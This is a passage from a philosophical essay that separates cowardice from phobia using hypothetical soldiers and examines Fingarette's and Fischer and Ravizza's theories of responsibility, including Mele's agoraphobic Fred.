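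This is neat, but it assumes that we already know which frightened people lack the capacity.

### Two soldiers

In The New York Times (2014), Chris Walsh, who has written a history of cowardice, defines a coward as a soldier who fails to do his duty because of excessive fear. He quotes George Washington, who confirmed a court-martial for cowardice in July 1775 and called the offense the most infamous crime a soldier could commit, because one officer's cowardice might destroy a whole army.

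Doyle is standing sentry at night on the road into a camp where eighty people are asleep. Shells begin to land closer to him. He knows nobody else is watching the road, but he is afraid of being killed and slips away.

Webb is in the same company. His sergeant orders him to carry a radio through a drainage tunnel to a platoon that has lost contact. Engineers have inspected the tunnel, and a dozen soldiers walked through it that morning. Webb believes it is safe and badly wants the platoon to have the radio. At the entrance his chest tightens and he cannot make himself go in. He offers to take the radio over the ridge instead, although the ridge is under enemy fire.

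People have proposed several ways to tell cowardice from phobia: whether the fear fits a real danger, whether the person agrees with his fear, whether new reasons would move him, and whether shame and reproach make sense to him.

**Does the fear fit a real danger?** Only Doyle's does, so this test separates him from Webb, but it makes Webb look like the coward. Walsh says we typically judge someone cowardly when his fear is out of proportion to the danger and leads him to fail in his duty. That describes Webb exactly but may not describe Doyle, since shells do kill people and he may have estimated the risk correctly. Doyle's mistake is giving that risk too much weight compared with the lives of eighty sleeping people.

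We also have to judge the fit by what the person could know at the time. Walsh describes the film *Force Majeure*, in which Tomas is having lunch with his family at a ski lodge when he sees an avalanche coming. He grabs his sunglasses and phone and runs, leaving his wife and children behind. The avalanche turns out to be controlled and harmless, but Tomas had good reason to think it was dangerous, and nobody would say he had a phobia.

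Whether a person agrees with his fear doesn't distinguish cowardice from phobia, because many cowards disagree with theirs. Doyle might think that no road is worth dying for and feel no conflict about leaving his post. But if he leaves thinking that he ought to stay, and despises himself for it, he is still a coward, and he disagrees with what he is doing just as Webb does.

Doyle and Webb still differ in what they believe about the danger. Doyle thinks that he is in danger and ought to face it, whereas Webb thinks that he ought to go in and that the tunnel is safe. Avoiding something one believes is safe is a much better sign of a phobia than avoiding something one thinks one ought to face, though not a perfect one, because some people with phobias sincerely overestimate the danger.

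**Would new reasons move him?** Doyle would go back to the road if a messenger told him that the guns had shifted to another target, and he might also go back if he learned that his brother was asleep in the camp. If a second team of engineers approved the tunnel, it would make no difference to Webb, who was already convinced that it was safe.

The news about the guns shows that the danger is smaller than Doyle thought, whereas the news about his brother shows that more is at stake. Webb's avoidance persists whatever he learns about the tunnel's safety, but he might conceivably go in if enough were at stake, for example if he heard a child screaming inside. Whether he would, and what that would show about his abilities, are questions about how phobics respond to incentives, and the definition of a phobia cannot answer them. The most useful of the four marks is that Doyle's retreat depends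 on how dangerous he thinks his post is, while Webb's refusal does not depend on how dangerous he thinks the tunnel is.

Reasons-responsiveness is harder to judge in people who act in an instant. Tomas had perhaps two seconds, and it is hard to say what new reason he could have responded to in that time. But he had time to grab his phone, which suggests that he could have noticed his children.

**Does he deserve shame and reproach?** Walsh says that an act of cowardice can haunt a soldier forever, and Doyle may well deserve to be haunted. Webb arguably has nothing to be ashamed of. He will probably feel ashamed anyway, but the feeling alone doesn't show that he deserves it.

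We also cannot clear Webb just because he did not choose to be afraid. Adams (1985), in *Involuntary Sins*, rejects the thesis that we are ethically accountable only for our voluntary actions and omissions. Adams thinks, for example, that others can blame us for being very angry even when we are trying hard not to be. If he is right, fear could be blameworthy in the same way.

There is a reason to treat Webb's fear differently, though. A man who is unjustly angry with a colleague can usually be reproached for thinking too little of the colleague. Webb's fear involves no low opinion of the platoon, and he is willing to cross the ridge under fire for its sake. Doyle's retreat does show how little the people in the camp matter to him when his own life is at risk. If his sergeant told him so, Doyle would understand the complaint and might return to the road, whereas the sergeant could tell Webb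 nothing that he isn't already telling himself.

So reproach suits Doyle better, but we worked this out from the two men's reasons for retreating. Someone who did not know those reasons could not use shame to find out which man was the coward.

### Why Webb is a problem for Fingarette

Unlike the deluded Jones, Webb is right about the tunnel, right about the platoon, and right about what he ought to do.

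In *Insanity and responsibility* (1972), Fingarette says that irrationality is a failure "even to grasp the relevance" of what is essentially relevant. Webb does grasp it, since he could explain to a new recruit why the engineers' inspection matters and why the platoon needs a radio. By this statement of the theory, he is not irrational and has no excuse of the kind Fingarette describes. But the formula that Camp quotes from Fingarette's book of the same year concerns the capacity to *respond* relevantly. Webb behaves at the entrance just as he would if he had never heard of the inspection, so by that formula he may well have an excuse.

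Fingarette could reply that fully grasping something means feeling its importance as well as knowing it. He wanted a test of insanity to cover emotions, and Webb does not feel that the tunnel is safe. This reply has some merit, but many airline passengers know that turbulence is harmless without feeling that it is, and they still stay in their seats and do as the crew asks. If their feelings show a failure to grasp what is relevant, that failure is too common to excuse anyone. Webb also feels as he should about the platoon.

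Fingarette could instead rely on the word "respond" and accept that a person can fail to respond in action alone. This gives a more plausible account of Webb, who judges correctly but has trouble acting on his judgement. However, the separate clause about control, which Fingarette opposed, is meant for exactly this difficulty. He must therefore either hold Webb fully responsible or admit that volitional capacity matters in its own right. He should admit that it matters. Otherwise he must say that a man who wrongly believes the tunnel will collapse has an excuse, and loses it when he sees that it won't, even though he is no better able to go in.

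There is a little clinical evidence that insight into a behaviour does not always bring control over it. Rotter's study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder found no significant relation between how much control they felt and how far they recognised their behaviour as irrational. If seeing that a compulsion is unreasonable were enough to master it, the patients with more insight should have felt more in control. The support is modest, since patients who feel in control may not be, and a compulsion to wash is not a phobia. The study also reviews work on cognitive therapy, which found subtle changes in thinking even in disorders that seem purely volitional. A closer examination of Webb might likewise find that his judgement is less sound than he reports.

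### Fear that persists against judgement

Philosophers call Webb's fear recalcitrant. In *Preparing for the worst*, Armitage (2025) defines a recalcitrant emotion as one that conflicts with a belief or judgement and does not subside when the person reasons against it. His main example is a passenger who is afraid of flying although he wholeheartedly believes he is safe.

Cognitivism, the theory that emotions are judgements or beliefs, would save Fingarette's view. If it is right, Webb's terror is, or includes, a judgement that the tunnel is dangerous, which he holds alongside his judgement that it is safe. He would then have a false belief after all and be much more like the deluded Jones. But most philosophers who write about recalcitrant emotions reject cognitivism, largely because of such cases. It implies that the nervous passenger believes a contradiction, which is a more serious kind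 of irrationality than he seems to show. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan objects that we should not attribute contradictory beliefs to people when a more charitable explanation is available.

It is still unclear what, if anything, is wrong with the passenger. Michael Brady holds that fear prepares a person to act and inclines him to believe that he is in danger. If he has decided that he is not in danger, the fear wastes his attention and energy, as preparing for a race he saw no need to run would. Brady also thinks it irrational to be inclined towards a belief one has already judged false. Armitage replies that a mere inclination is not enough to make someone irrational. Someone watching a campfire may feel a passing urge to put his hand in it, but we do not call him irrational if he does not act on the urge. A passenger who boards the plane despite his fear seems to deserve credit for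 being rational.

Sabine Döring holds that feeling a recalcitrant fear is not irrational, but that a person becomes irrational when he lets it affect what he does or how he reasons. If he gives up his flight and takes a longer, more expensive train journey out of fear, he acts against his own judgement of what he should do, so his action is akratic. By the same account, Webb is not irrational when he stands shaking at the entrance, but he becomes irrational when he refuses to go in.

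This does not excuse Webb, because akrasia is an everyday failing and people do not usually escape blame by saying that they knew better. The self-despising Doyle is akratic too. Aristotle avoided the problem by saying that people with morbid conditions are incontinent only by analogy, but he gave no test for when the analogy holds. Döring's account concerns rationality, not blame, so anyone who wants to excuse Webb still has to show that he could not have resisted his fear or that it would be unfair to expect him to.

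Armitage better explains how a phobic can behave so sensibly without being deluded. He points out that a frightened passenger may plan what to do in a crash without judging that the plane will crash. The passenger *accepts* that it will, meaning that he treats this as true when planning. We often accept things we don't believe, but we usually have a reason to, and the passenger has none. Armitage therefore calls the passenger's reasoning practically irrational. Webb might likewise stand at the tunnel entrance and work out how far he could crawl if the roof came down. He could carefully account for the tunnel's length and the radio's weight while still believing that the roof is perfectly sound.

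Fingarette could use this idea to describe a failure of rationality that lies in how a person uses what he knows and does not depend on a false belief. But it cannot be Webb's whole excuse, because the nervous passenger reasons in the same way and we still expect him to take his flight.

### Whether all fear resists judgement

So far, Webb's fear has differed from Doyle's in that it persists against his better judgement. Paytas (2021), in *Be Not Afraid*, argues that this is true of all fear. He mainly defends a view close to the Stoics', that the best response to danger is to have no fear. On this view, courage is second best, because a courageous person still has to overcome an urge to run. To make this argument, he needs to say exactly what fear is.

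Paytas first argues that fear is more than bodily alarm. Two boxers wait in their locker rooms with pounding hearts and sweaty palms. The challenger is eager to enter the ring, while the champion thinks about faking an injury. Only the champion is afraid. Paytas then argues that bodily alarm and a wish to avoid the danger are not enough for fear either. He imagines a large young man in a pub challenging Lennox Lewis, the former heavyweight champion, to a fight. Lewis feels the alarm and wants to take his friends elsewhere, but only because he thinks fighting a heckler is pointless. If he came to think he ought to fight, his wish to leave would vanish without a struggle. Paytas calls this value-driven avoidance.

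On his definition, real fear requires bodily arousal at a perceived danger and a motivation to avoid it that would not disappear at once if the person judged that she ought to face the danger. She need not actually make that judgement. A surfer who sees a shark and swims for the shore is doing what she thinks best, but she is afraid if she would still want to swim away after realising that she had to rescue a child near the shark.

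If Paytas is right, a stubborn motivation does not distinguish phobics from cowards. Doyle would still want to run even if he were fully convinced he ought to stay. Paytas's example of a skydiver, who need not have a phobia, shows how ordinary this is. The skydiver has long looked forward to the jump and is sure he ought to go through with it, but when he sees the open sky from the edge of the platform, he cannot bring himself to jump.

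This makes Doyle and Webb more alike, but a difference remains. Paytas asks what would happen to the urge if the person changed her mind about what to do but still thought the danger just as great. Armitage's nervous passenger has changed his mind about the danger itself. Doyle's fear would survive the thought "I ought to stay", but it would fade if he learned that the guns had moved. Webb's fear survives both changes of mind. Paytas's definition also concerns motivation, not conduct. A brave sentry might feel the same urge as Doyle and remain on the road. The persistence of the urge therefore does not show that Doyle had to give in to it.

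Paytas's distinction also suggests that people often compare the phobic with a calm deserter rather than a coward. Another sentry, who feels no fear, might decide that the army's cause is not worth his life and walk away as calmly as Lewis leaves the pub. His avoidance would be entirely reasoned. Walsh would not call him a coward, because he has no excessive fear, and Aristotle probably would not either. (He might still count as one if cowardice only means giving one's own danger too much weight.) An ordinary coward like Doyle is driven partly by a fear he did not choose. People who treat cowardice as pure choice and phobia as pure compulsion are describing the deserter, and they make the coward's retreat look more deliberate than it usually is.

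### The coward who claims a phobia

At his court-martial, Doyle might say that he has a phobia of explosions. Paytas admits that it is often hard to tell from the outside whether someone is avoiding a danger out of fear or because of his values, and that sometimes we can only ask what he would have done if his judgement had been different.

Phobias do at least have histories. If Doyle has avoided firework displays for years and once turned down a well-paid job at a quarry, this would support his claim to have a phobia, especially if he had nothing to gain at the time by seeming afraid. If he worked happily on artillery ranges until shells began to fall near him, the court should not believe him.

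The result will sometimes depend on who bears the burden of proof. Fingarette describes the general American position in 1966, which varied somewhat between jurisdictions. The law presumed that a defendant was sane, but once the defence produced some evidence of insanity, the prosecution had to prove his sanity beyond reasonable doubt. A coward with a plausible story would do well under such a rule. The later disability of mind doctrine puts the burden on the defence, which would make it harder for him to succeed, but also harder for a genuine phobic who had been too embarrassed ever to see a doctor.

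Even if Doyle has a phobia of enclosed spaces, it does not excuse his leaving an open road, because it has nothing to do with why he left. Webb's case is harder if his tunnel comes out at a place under heavy fire, since he might then refuse both because he cannot bear tunnels and because he does not want to be shot at. His offer to cross the ridge would be good evidence that the tunnel was the real obstacle. If he refused the ridge as well, the court would have to ask whether he would have entered the tunnel if the far end had been quiet.

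People may also be sincerely mistaken about themselves. Kierkegaard, whom Walsh discusses in The New York Times, believed that people disguise cowardice as humility, common sense or even pride. A diagnosis could disguise it too, and a man who used one to excuse himself might honestly believe the excuse.

Doyle could also have an excuse unrelated to phobia. Suppose he had been under bombardment for four months and had barely slept for a week. Walsh thinks that contempt for cowardice in war may be fading, partly because we know that reactions to fear depend on factors such as cortisol levels and that past traumas can leave people less able to cope. Cortisol alone is not much of an excuse, because sentries who stay at their posts have it too. Exhaustion is a better one. Fingarette wrote in a 1966 article that exhaustion typically excuses a person who did not bring it on by negligence, though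 it does not make him insane, because it is a temporary effect of outside circumstances and not part of his makeup. An exhausted Doyle might therefore be neither phobic nor a coward.

### The phobic who could have sought treatment

Suppose Webb has known about his phobia for ten years. He joined a company that he knew worked underground, told nobody and never sought treatment. The usual treatment is exposure therapy, in which the patient approaches the feared thing in small steps, and it often works. We might then blame Webb for still having the phobia, even if he could do nothing about it at the tunnel entrance.

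Fingarette's earlier view is more favourable to Webb than his later one. In 1966 he described mental disease as something that a person suffers involuntarily. One of the questions he proposed for a jury was whether the source of the defendant's trouble was, at the time of the act, relatively independent of his own intentional acts or negligence. The phrase "at the time" favours Webb, who could not get rid of his phobia by an act of will when the sergeant gave the order. Under Fingarette's later disability of mind doctrine, a jury considers whether the defendant was to blame for his condition. Aristotle would not call people incontinent even when their morbid condition came from habit.

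Comparing Webb to a drunk who has made himself unable to respond is not quite fair, because the drunk did something to bring about his condition, while Webb only failed to get treatment that might have ended a condition he never chose. That failure is blameworthy only if he could have got treatment and had reason to think that other people might one day depend on his getting it. An office clerk who dislikes tunnels and lives in a flat part of the country has no duty to spend months getting over it. If the army conscripts him and sends him underground, he is not at fault for not having done so.

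Blaming people for avoiding treatment raises a further difficulty. Exposure therapy requires a patient to face what he fears, so a phobia may itself keep him out of the clinic, most clearly when he is terrified of doctors or needles. To blame him for remaining untreated, we would have to show that he was able to seek help, and this raises the same doubt about his abilities as his original refusal did.

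Warning his sergeant would have been easier for Webb, since he could have done it without going near a tunnel. Perhaps he said nothing because he was afraid of looking foolish. If so, he gave his embarrassment more weight than the safety of people who might need him, which was ordinary cowardice. A court could reasonably punish him for his silence and still excuse him for stopping at the entrance.

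## Reasons-responsive mechanisms and the man who cannot leave his house

Webb knew that he ought to carry the radio through the tunnel, but he did not go in. Fingarette's criterion has no separate clause for someone who judges correctly and then fails to act. Fischer and Ravizza's theory does, because it sets separate standards for recognising reasons and for acting on them. But its standard for acting is so low that nearly everyone with a phobia meets it, including a man who has not left his house for ten years.

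### Guidance control

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, holds that a person can be responsible for what he did even if he could not have done anything else. Most people assume that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, which Fischer calls regulative control. His view owes much to a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In the version that Coates and Swenson give, a woman commits a murder for her own reasons. A neuroscientist is standing by to ensure that she commits it if she shows any sign of changing her mind. She shows no such sign, so he does nothing. She could not have avoided the murder, but she seems just as guilty as she would if he had not been there.

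Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility depends on how an action actually comes about, and they call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". As Todd and Tognazzini state the definition, an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.

Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the mechanism behind an action, such as deliberation, responds to reasons, rather than whether the person does. Cyr and Tognazzini explain why in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*. Responsiveness is a capacity, so we have to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. If the murderer had seen a good reason to spare her victim, the neuroscientist would have made her kill him anyway, so she seems unresponsive as a person. Her own deliberation may still have been responsive,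 because it would have led her to spare him if nobody had interfered. Fischer and Ravizza can therefore hold her responsible by looking at the process she actually used.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which rules out a process somebody has secretly implanted in his brain. According to Fischer, people normally come to own their mechanisms during their moral education. They learn that their choices affect the world, and they accept that they are fair targets for reactions such as resentment. If they base these beliefs appropriately on the evidence, they have "taken responsibility" for the mechanism.

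The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks this condition is too strong. He imagines Phil, who has thought hard about free will and decided that nobody is ever truly responsible. Phil still cares about other people's welfare and acts accordingly. Because he does not accept that he is a fair target for resentment, the theory implies that he is not responsible for what he does. Fischer has said that he would consider dropping the condition and keeping the others.

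### How responsive a mechanism must be

Fischer and Ravizza (1998) look for a standard of responsiveness between two extremes. A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever it operated and there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise the reason and act on it. This standard is too strict, because we still hold someone responsible for taking a third glass of wine against her better judgement, even though she has failed to act on a sufficient reason.

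A mechanism is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. This standard is too lenient, because the agent's one reason might be crazy. The philosopher Michael McKenna gives the example of Edwina, who helps Edward and would have refrained only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap. Even if she would also have refrained had he just been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic, her responses would still lack a sensible pattern.

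Fischer and Ravizza adopt the standard of moderate responsiveness. It requires an agent to recognize reasons in an understandable pattern (regular receptivity) and to react to a reason in at least one possible scenario (weak reactivity). Both requirements hold fixed the kind of mechanism. The pattern must include some moral reasons and make sense to a third party who understands the agent's values and beliefs. The reason the agent reacts to need not be moral.

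The third party is an idealised, sane and reasonable interviewer who checks that the agent is in touch with reality, and Edwina would not pass the interview.

Fischer and Ravizza require only a single reaction because they believe that reactivity is "all of a piece". If a mechanism can react to any reason to do otherwise, they say, "it can react to all such reasons." Suppose a man claims that he cannot get up before eight, even when his daughter needs a lift to school, but gets up at five on the first day of the fishing season. His wife will reasonably conclude that he could have got up for his daughter too. We cannot argue in the same way about recognition, because a man who sees that rain is a reason to take an umbrella may still not see that he is humiliating his brother.

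The low standard also keeps habitual weakness of will from becoming an excuse. If responsibility required people to act regularly on the reasons they saw, a man who gave in to every temptation could defend himself by pointing out how often he gave in. Fischer and Ravizza can hold him responsible as long as some reason would have stopped him.

### Fred and the fire

In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) set out Mele's best-known objection before answering it. Fred has agoraphobia so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, though his family has often tried to persuade him and has offered him many incentives. He recently missed his daughter's wedding. But Fred is more afraid of raging fires than of going out, so if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding.

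To apply the theory, we first identify the process that kept Fred at home. Suppose it was his practical reasoning, distorted by fear. We hold that kind of process fixed and ask which reasons he would recognise. He can see that the wedding is a reason to go out. Presumably he would also see a funeral or a sick grandchild as a reason, but not a strange cat on the lawn. Fred is therefore regularly receptive, because an outsider could easily understand this pattern and some of the reasons in it are moral. He knows, for example, that his absence will hurt his daughter.

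In the fire scenario, Fred has sufficient reason to leave, recognises it and leaves because of it. Mele stipulates that this happens by the right sort of causal sequence, so Fred does not, for instance, stumble out of the door by accident. One such scenario is enough for weak reactivity, even though Fred is only saving his own life. If a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any other, then Fred's mechanism can react to the wedding as well as the fire. Fischer and Ravizza accept this and say that Fred's mechanism can respond even to the reason he actually had.

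If the mechanism is also his own, Fred exercised guidance control in staying at home and is responsible for missing the wedding. Mele finds this hard to believe, since only something as frightening as a raging fire would get Fred to leave the house. Fischer and Ravizza use what they call tracing to deal with people who, like a drunk, are responsible for their own incapacity. Tracing doesn't apply here, because Fred is not responsible for his agoraphobia.

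Ownership doesn't offer the theory a better way out, because it would excuse Fred only if he had given up hope of leaving. Fischer and Ravizza compare an addict who takes a drug because he knows it is futile to resist with a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken. Both are passive about what happens next, and Fischer says that neither meets the condition of seeing that his choices make a difference. After ten years, Fred may well feel the same way about his front door. But suppose he had a twin with exactly the same phobia who still put on his coat every Sunday and tried the door. The twin would own his mechanism and be responsible for staying in, while Fred would be excused because he had stopped trying.

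### Fred and a coward compared

Carl, the walker who turned back from the footbridge because he thought he might slip, helps to show how little the theory requires. In an example with invented figures, Fred has sufficient reason to leave his house in ten possible situations, and Carl has sufficient reason to cross a high bridge in ten. Fred recognises the reason in nine of his situations but goes out in one, when there is a fire. Carl also recognises the reason in nine, but he crosses in five, including the one with a net under the planks.

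Neither man is strongly responsive, since each fails to act on several reasons he recognises. Both are weakly responsive, because each acts on at least one. Both are also moderately responsive by Fischer and Ravizza's definition, provided the nine reasons each man recognises form an understandable pattern. Carl acts on four more occasions, but this makes no difference to whether he is responsible.

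The theory needs a stricter reactivity requirement to separate the two men. McKenna suggests one stronger than Fischer and Ravizza's but weaker than their receptivity requirement. If it required two reactions, for example, Carl would pass and Fred would fail. If it required each man to act regularly on the reasons he saw, Fred would clearly fail, and Carl would pass only if five times out of ten counts as regular. Following a remark of Mele's, McKenna acknowledges that it is hard to specify how much weaker reactivity should be than receptivity. Choosing a number because it separates Fred from Carl would not explain why Fred has an excuse.

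### Responsible but not to blame

Fischer and Ravizza accept that their theory implies that Fred is responsible, but reply that being responsible for an act does not make a person blameworthy for it, since people are responsible for many morally neutral acts. On their view, a responsible person is an apt target for reactions such as resentment, but it does not follow that anyone ought, all things considered, to resent that person. They would not be inclined to blame Fred. But they distinguish him from a person with a genuinely irresistible urge, and from one whose brain someone else is manipulating, because those people lack control altogether. They add that Fred's need for such a drastic incentive could help philosophers develop a more nuanced theory of blame.

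Responsibility and blame are different, but neutral acts are a poor parallel for Fred's case. Nobody blames a man for putting on his left shoe first, because there is nothing wrong with it. But Fred wrongs his daughter by missing her wedding, unless he has an excuse. If he is not to blame, he must have one, and the only candidate is his phobia. So either blame requires more control than guidance control provides, or Fred is excused because going out would be so terrible for him, as a threat excuses someone who had full control of what he did. Fischer and Ravizza do not choose between these, and they say they have left the theory of blame for later work. Their reply defends their definition but doesn't explain why we should excuse Fred.

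Six years later Fischer was more accommodating. He said he was not sure what to make of cases like Fred's and was open to a stricter reactivity condition of the kind Mele had suggested. He pictured this as a set of "spheres of responsiveness". If only a reason in the outer spheres would move someone, he might not be responsive enough to be responsible. Fischer did not try to say where the border should be. He thought the change was consistent with the view that reactivity is all of a piece, since an agent who can react to any reason may still find it very hard to react to one in a particular context.

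The claim is consistent with the revised view but is no longer much needed. Fischer and Ravizza used it to explain why one reaction was enough, and on the revised view one may not be enough. Todd and Tognazzini report that many critics have attacked the claim, and that Fischer has argued that the theory's fundamentals could survive without it.

Phobias are a good reason to give it up. The angler uses a single ability, getting out of bed, for some reasons and not for others, and a school run doesn't make getting up any harder. Fred's fire gives him a reason to leave, but it also gives him a second fear, which pushes him towards the door while the first holds him back. A man may swim two hundred metres with a shark behind him but be unable to do it in the local pool, and his family would be wrong to conclude that he wasn't really trying there.

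### Stricter conditions

A refinement proposed in 2014 distinguishes weakly sufficient from strongly sufficient reasons and changes the reactivity clause accordingly. A weakly sufficient reason could naturally be understood as one that just tips the balance in favour of an action, and a strongly sufficient reason as one that far outweighs the reasons against it. A responsible agent would then have to be able to act on some weakly sufficient reasons. The fire is a strongly sufficient reason, so it would no longer count against Fred.

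But suppose Fred is also terrified of wasps, and a single wasp in the kitchen would send him into the street. A wasp is at most a slight reason to step outside, so he would now meet the stricter condition, although he would be no more able to go to the wedding. And his daughter's wedding was already more than a slight reason to go out. The fire would have driven him out because it frightened him so much, and how frightening something is differs from how good a reason it gives.

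Coates and Swenson keep Fischer and Ravizza's threshold but hold that people above it can be responsible to different degrees. Marcia has promised to pick you up at the airport. She is depressed, has trouble getting off the couch and never comes. Thomas makes the same promise but stays at home because one of his favourite films is on television. Both would have gone out to collect a million dollars or escape a fire, so both are weakly reactive, yet Thomas seems much more to blame.

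On their account, Thomas is more responsible because he would have kept his promise if things had been only slightly different, for example if he had felt a little less lazy or if there had been something duller on television. Marcia would have gone out only for something as unusual as the fire or the million dollars. How reactive someone is therefore depends on how similar the actual world is to the nearest possible world in which the same mechanism reacts to a sufficient reason. Coates and Swenson think this is also what it means to say that keeping the promise was harder for Marcia.

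They treat receptivity as a matter of degree too. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store, and knowing there were security cameras would have deterred either of them. Their reactivity looks much the same, but Alexandra is less responsible because people her age have less grasp of why moral reasons matter. For a phobic like Fred, who understands what a wedding means, the important measure is reactivity. This measure sensibly makes Carl more responsible than Fred, since a net would get Carl across the bridge, but it would take a fire to get Fred out of his house.

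But a situation that would get someone to act can be unusual without being the only kind that would, and it can be common without making it any easier for him to act. Suppose that Fred lives next to a fireworks factory and that fires there regularly spread to his house. A world in which he runs into the street is now very similar to the actual one, but he is no more able to attend a wedding. Coates and Swenson offer a partial answer when they discuss the neuroscientist. They say that we should ignore facts that are causally isolated from the act, and the presence of a factory that was not burning on the day of the wedding may be such a fact. We would then ask how much Fred's own situation would have to change before he left the house. This is a better measure of difficulty, but it no longer depends simply on how similar two worlds are.

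Cyr and Tognazzini discuss a more unusual case, devised by the philosopher Yishai Cohen, in which facts outside a person also affect what she would do. In Zoe's world, people can murder someone merely by willing it, and the victim can survive by willing the attempt to fail. Zoe travels back twenty years and tries to kill her younger self, who wills the attempt to fail. There is no possible situation in which the girl lets the attempt succeed, because then no older Zoe would exist to make it. The girl therefore seems unresponsive to reasons on Fischer and Ravizza's definition. She would seem responsive if the attacker were a stranger, although nothing about her would be different. Cyr and Tognazzini argue that Cohen's objection to the theory fails. Still, the case makes it tempting to treat what someone would do in other situations as evidence of a capacity rather than the capacity itself.

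We could instead ask how often a mechanism has responded to reasons over a stretch of the person's actual life, rather than count possible situations. This works for Fred, whose family has tested him for ten years, but less well for Webb if he had never been near a tunnel before the sergeant gave his order, since there would be no past cases to count.

### Brink and Nelkin on volitional capacity

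Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, reject the idea that responsibility requires less reactivity than receptivity. They think blame presupposes a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. A person has that opportunity only if she can tell right from wrong, can act on that judgement, and nothing in her situation, such as coercion, takes the opportunity away. They object that weak responsiveness counts a person as responsive even if only one extreme circumstance would move her. Their own version of moderate responsiveness requires her to recognise sufficient reasons regularly and to act on them regularly, though they deliberately leave "regularly" vague.

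They list paralysing fears among the obstacles to volitional capacity, along with clinical depression and damage to the prefrontal cortex, and suggest that some cases of agoraphobia may qualify. To qualify, the fear must be neither conquerable nor circumventable, a distinction they take from Mele. An alcoholic conquers his craving if he simply resists it, and circumvents it if he throws out his liquor and stops seeing his old drinking partners. Fred has apparently never conquered his fear, but he may have been able to circumvent it by asking his daughter to hold the wedding in his living room. If he was too proud to ask, she could reasonably resent that without blaming him for staying indoors.

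Brink and Nelkin assess the responsiveness of whole people, not of mechanisms. Fred responds to reasons in most of his life. He may pay his bills on time and ring his sister when she is ill. If all these situations counted, he would easily pass as a regular responder despite his phobia. Brink and Nelkin suggest that when we ask whether someone could have overcome a fear to do her duty, it may be better to consider only situations in which she faced fears of comparable kind or magnitude. For Fred, those are the occasions on which he has reason to go out, and he fails to do so on nearly all of them.

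A low success rate is evidence of an incapacity, but not proof. Suppose that another walker cares about nobody and would cross a high bridge only if someone paid him. He too might recognise nine reasons and act on one. It would be absurd to excuse him because other people's injuries so rarely move him. Brink and Nelkin can avoid this result because they hold that responsibility depends on having a capacity, not on using it well. But then we need to know why someone's rate is low. The selfish walker crosses without a struggle as soon as he sees something in it for himself, while Fred may stay indoors even when being at the wedding is what he wants most.

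Brink and Nelkin's proposed change comes closest to explaining Fred's excuse. It ties the excuse to the capacity to do as he judges best when he is this frightened, which he may really lack. But it does not show that he lacks it, and a critic may insist that he has the capacity and merely finds it dreadful to use. This is the dispute over whether a phobia removes an ability or makes using it more distressing.

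### What the fire sets off

Fischer and Ravizza's argument about Fred assumes that the process that kept him at home would also take him out of a burning house. If a different process would take him out, his leaving would be no evidence about the mechanism he actually used, just as Petra's crossing the bridge in her sleep would be no evidence about hers. Coates and Swenson find it plausible that the same mechanism would lead Marcia to leave her burning apartment, but they do not say how we could tell that it is the same.

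Fred might smell smoke, work out that the stairs will soon be impassable and decide that he would rather face the street. This is deliberation, and the same process may have kept him indoors on the day of the wedding. Or he might see flames and be on the pavement before he has had time to think. This looks more like a reflex, and a reflex is hardly what made him decline his daughter's invitation. Mele seems to have something like deliberation in mind, since he says that the fire would move Fred to decide to leave, or to leave intentionally. But in a real case we might not know which had happened, and Fred might not either.

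Even when we know what happened, we have to choose how to describe the mechanism behind Fred's behavior. If the mechanism is practical reasoning, it operates both on the day of the wedding and during the fire, and Fred is responsible. If the mechanism is a fear of the outdoors overpowering him, it does not operate during the fire, because the fear does not overpower him then. To be responsible, Fred would have to react to some other reason while the fear was overpowering him, which is impossible, so he is not responsible.

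Narrow descriptions can excuse anybody, even though the narrower one may seem more accurate here. We could describe Carl's mechanism as deliberation in which the risk of slipping outweighs a friend's broken ankle. That mechanism would never take him across the bridge to help his friend, and if we added enough detail to the description, it would never take him across for any reason. Carl would then have the same excuse as Fred. Without a principle for deciding when two mechanisms are of the same kind, a defender of the theory can reach whichever verdict he already favours.

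McKenna has sketched such a principle, based on how morally competent people interpret one another's actions. It fits the clear cases, since most of us would treat sleepwalking and deliberation as different processes. It is less helpful with Fred, because competent people disagree about how to interpret his behaviour. His daughter may think fear overpowered him, while her husband thinks he weighed his own comfort against her happiness.

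Other philosophers avoid the problem by not using mechanisms. *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered* (2023) agrees with Brink that responsiveness is a property of whole agents and not of "submechanisms". But these philosophers then need another way to hold Frankfurt's murderer responsible. They could say that she had an ordinary capacity to respond to reasons, and that she kept it even though the neuroscientist was ready to stop her from using it.

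They must also decide which situations to compare, and "comparable kind or magnitude" could be as elastic as "same kind of mechanism". But they have a better starting point, the obstacle the person actually faced. On the day of the wedding, Fred had to overcome his fear of going out when nothing more frightening was driving him from the house. Situations in which he is running away from something worse are therefore weak evidence of whether he could have overcome that fear.

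### Tony and the reason he cannot see

Like Fred, Tony meets both clauses but seems not to be responsible. Todd and Tognazzini offered him as a counterexample to the theory. Tony cannot see your pain as a reason not to slap you, but he recognises a wide range of other reasons, many of them moral, and he sometimes refrains from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her. He is therefore regularly receptive and weakly reactive.

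Fischer and Ravizza might say that Tony's pattern of recognition makes no sense, so he is not regularly receptive. This would excuse him for slapping you, but also for slapping Jessica, because he acts from the same mechanism in both cases. Yet he understands perfectly well that Jessica's pain counts. Their account therefore makes him responsible for too much if his pattern is understandable and too little if it is not. They could reply that he acts from a different mechanism with you, but they would then be choosing the mechanism to fit the verdict.

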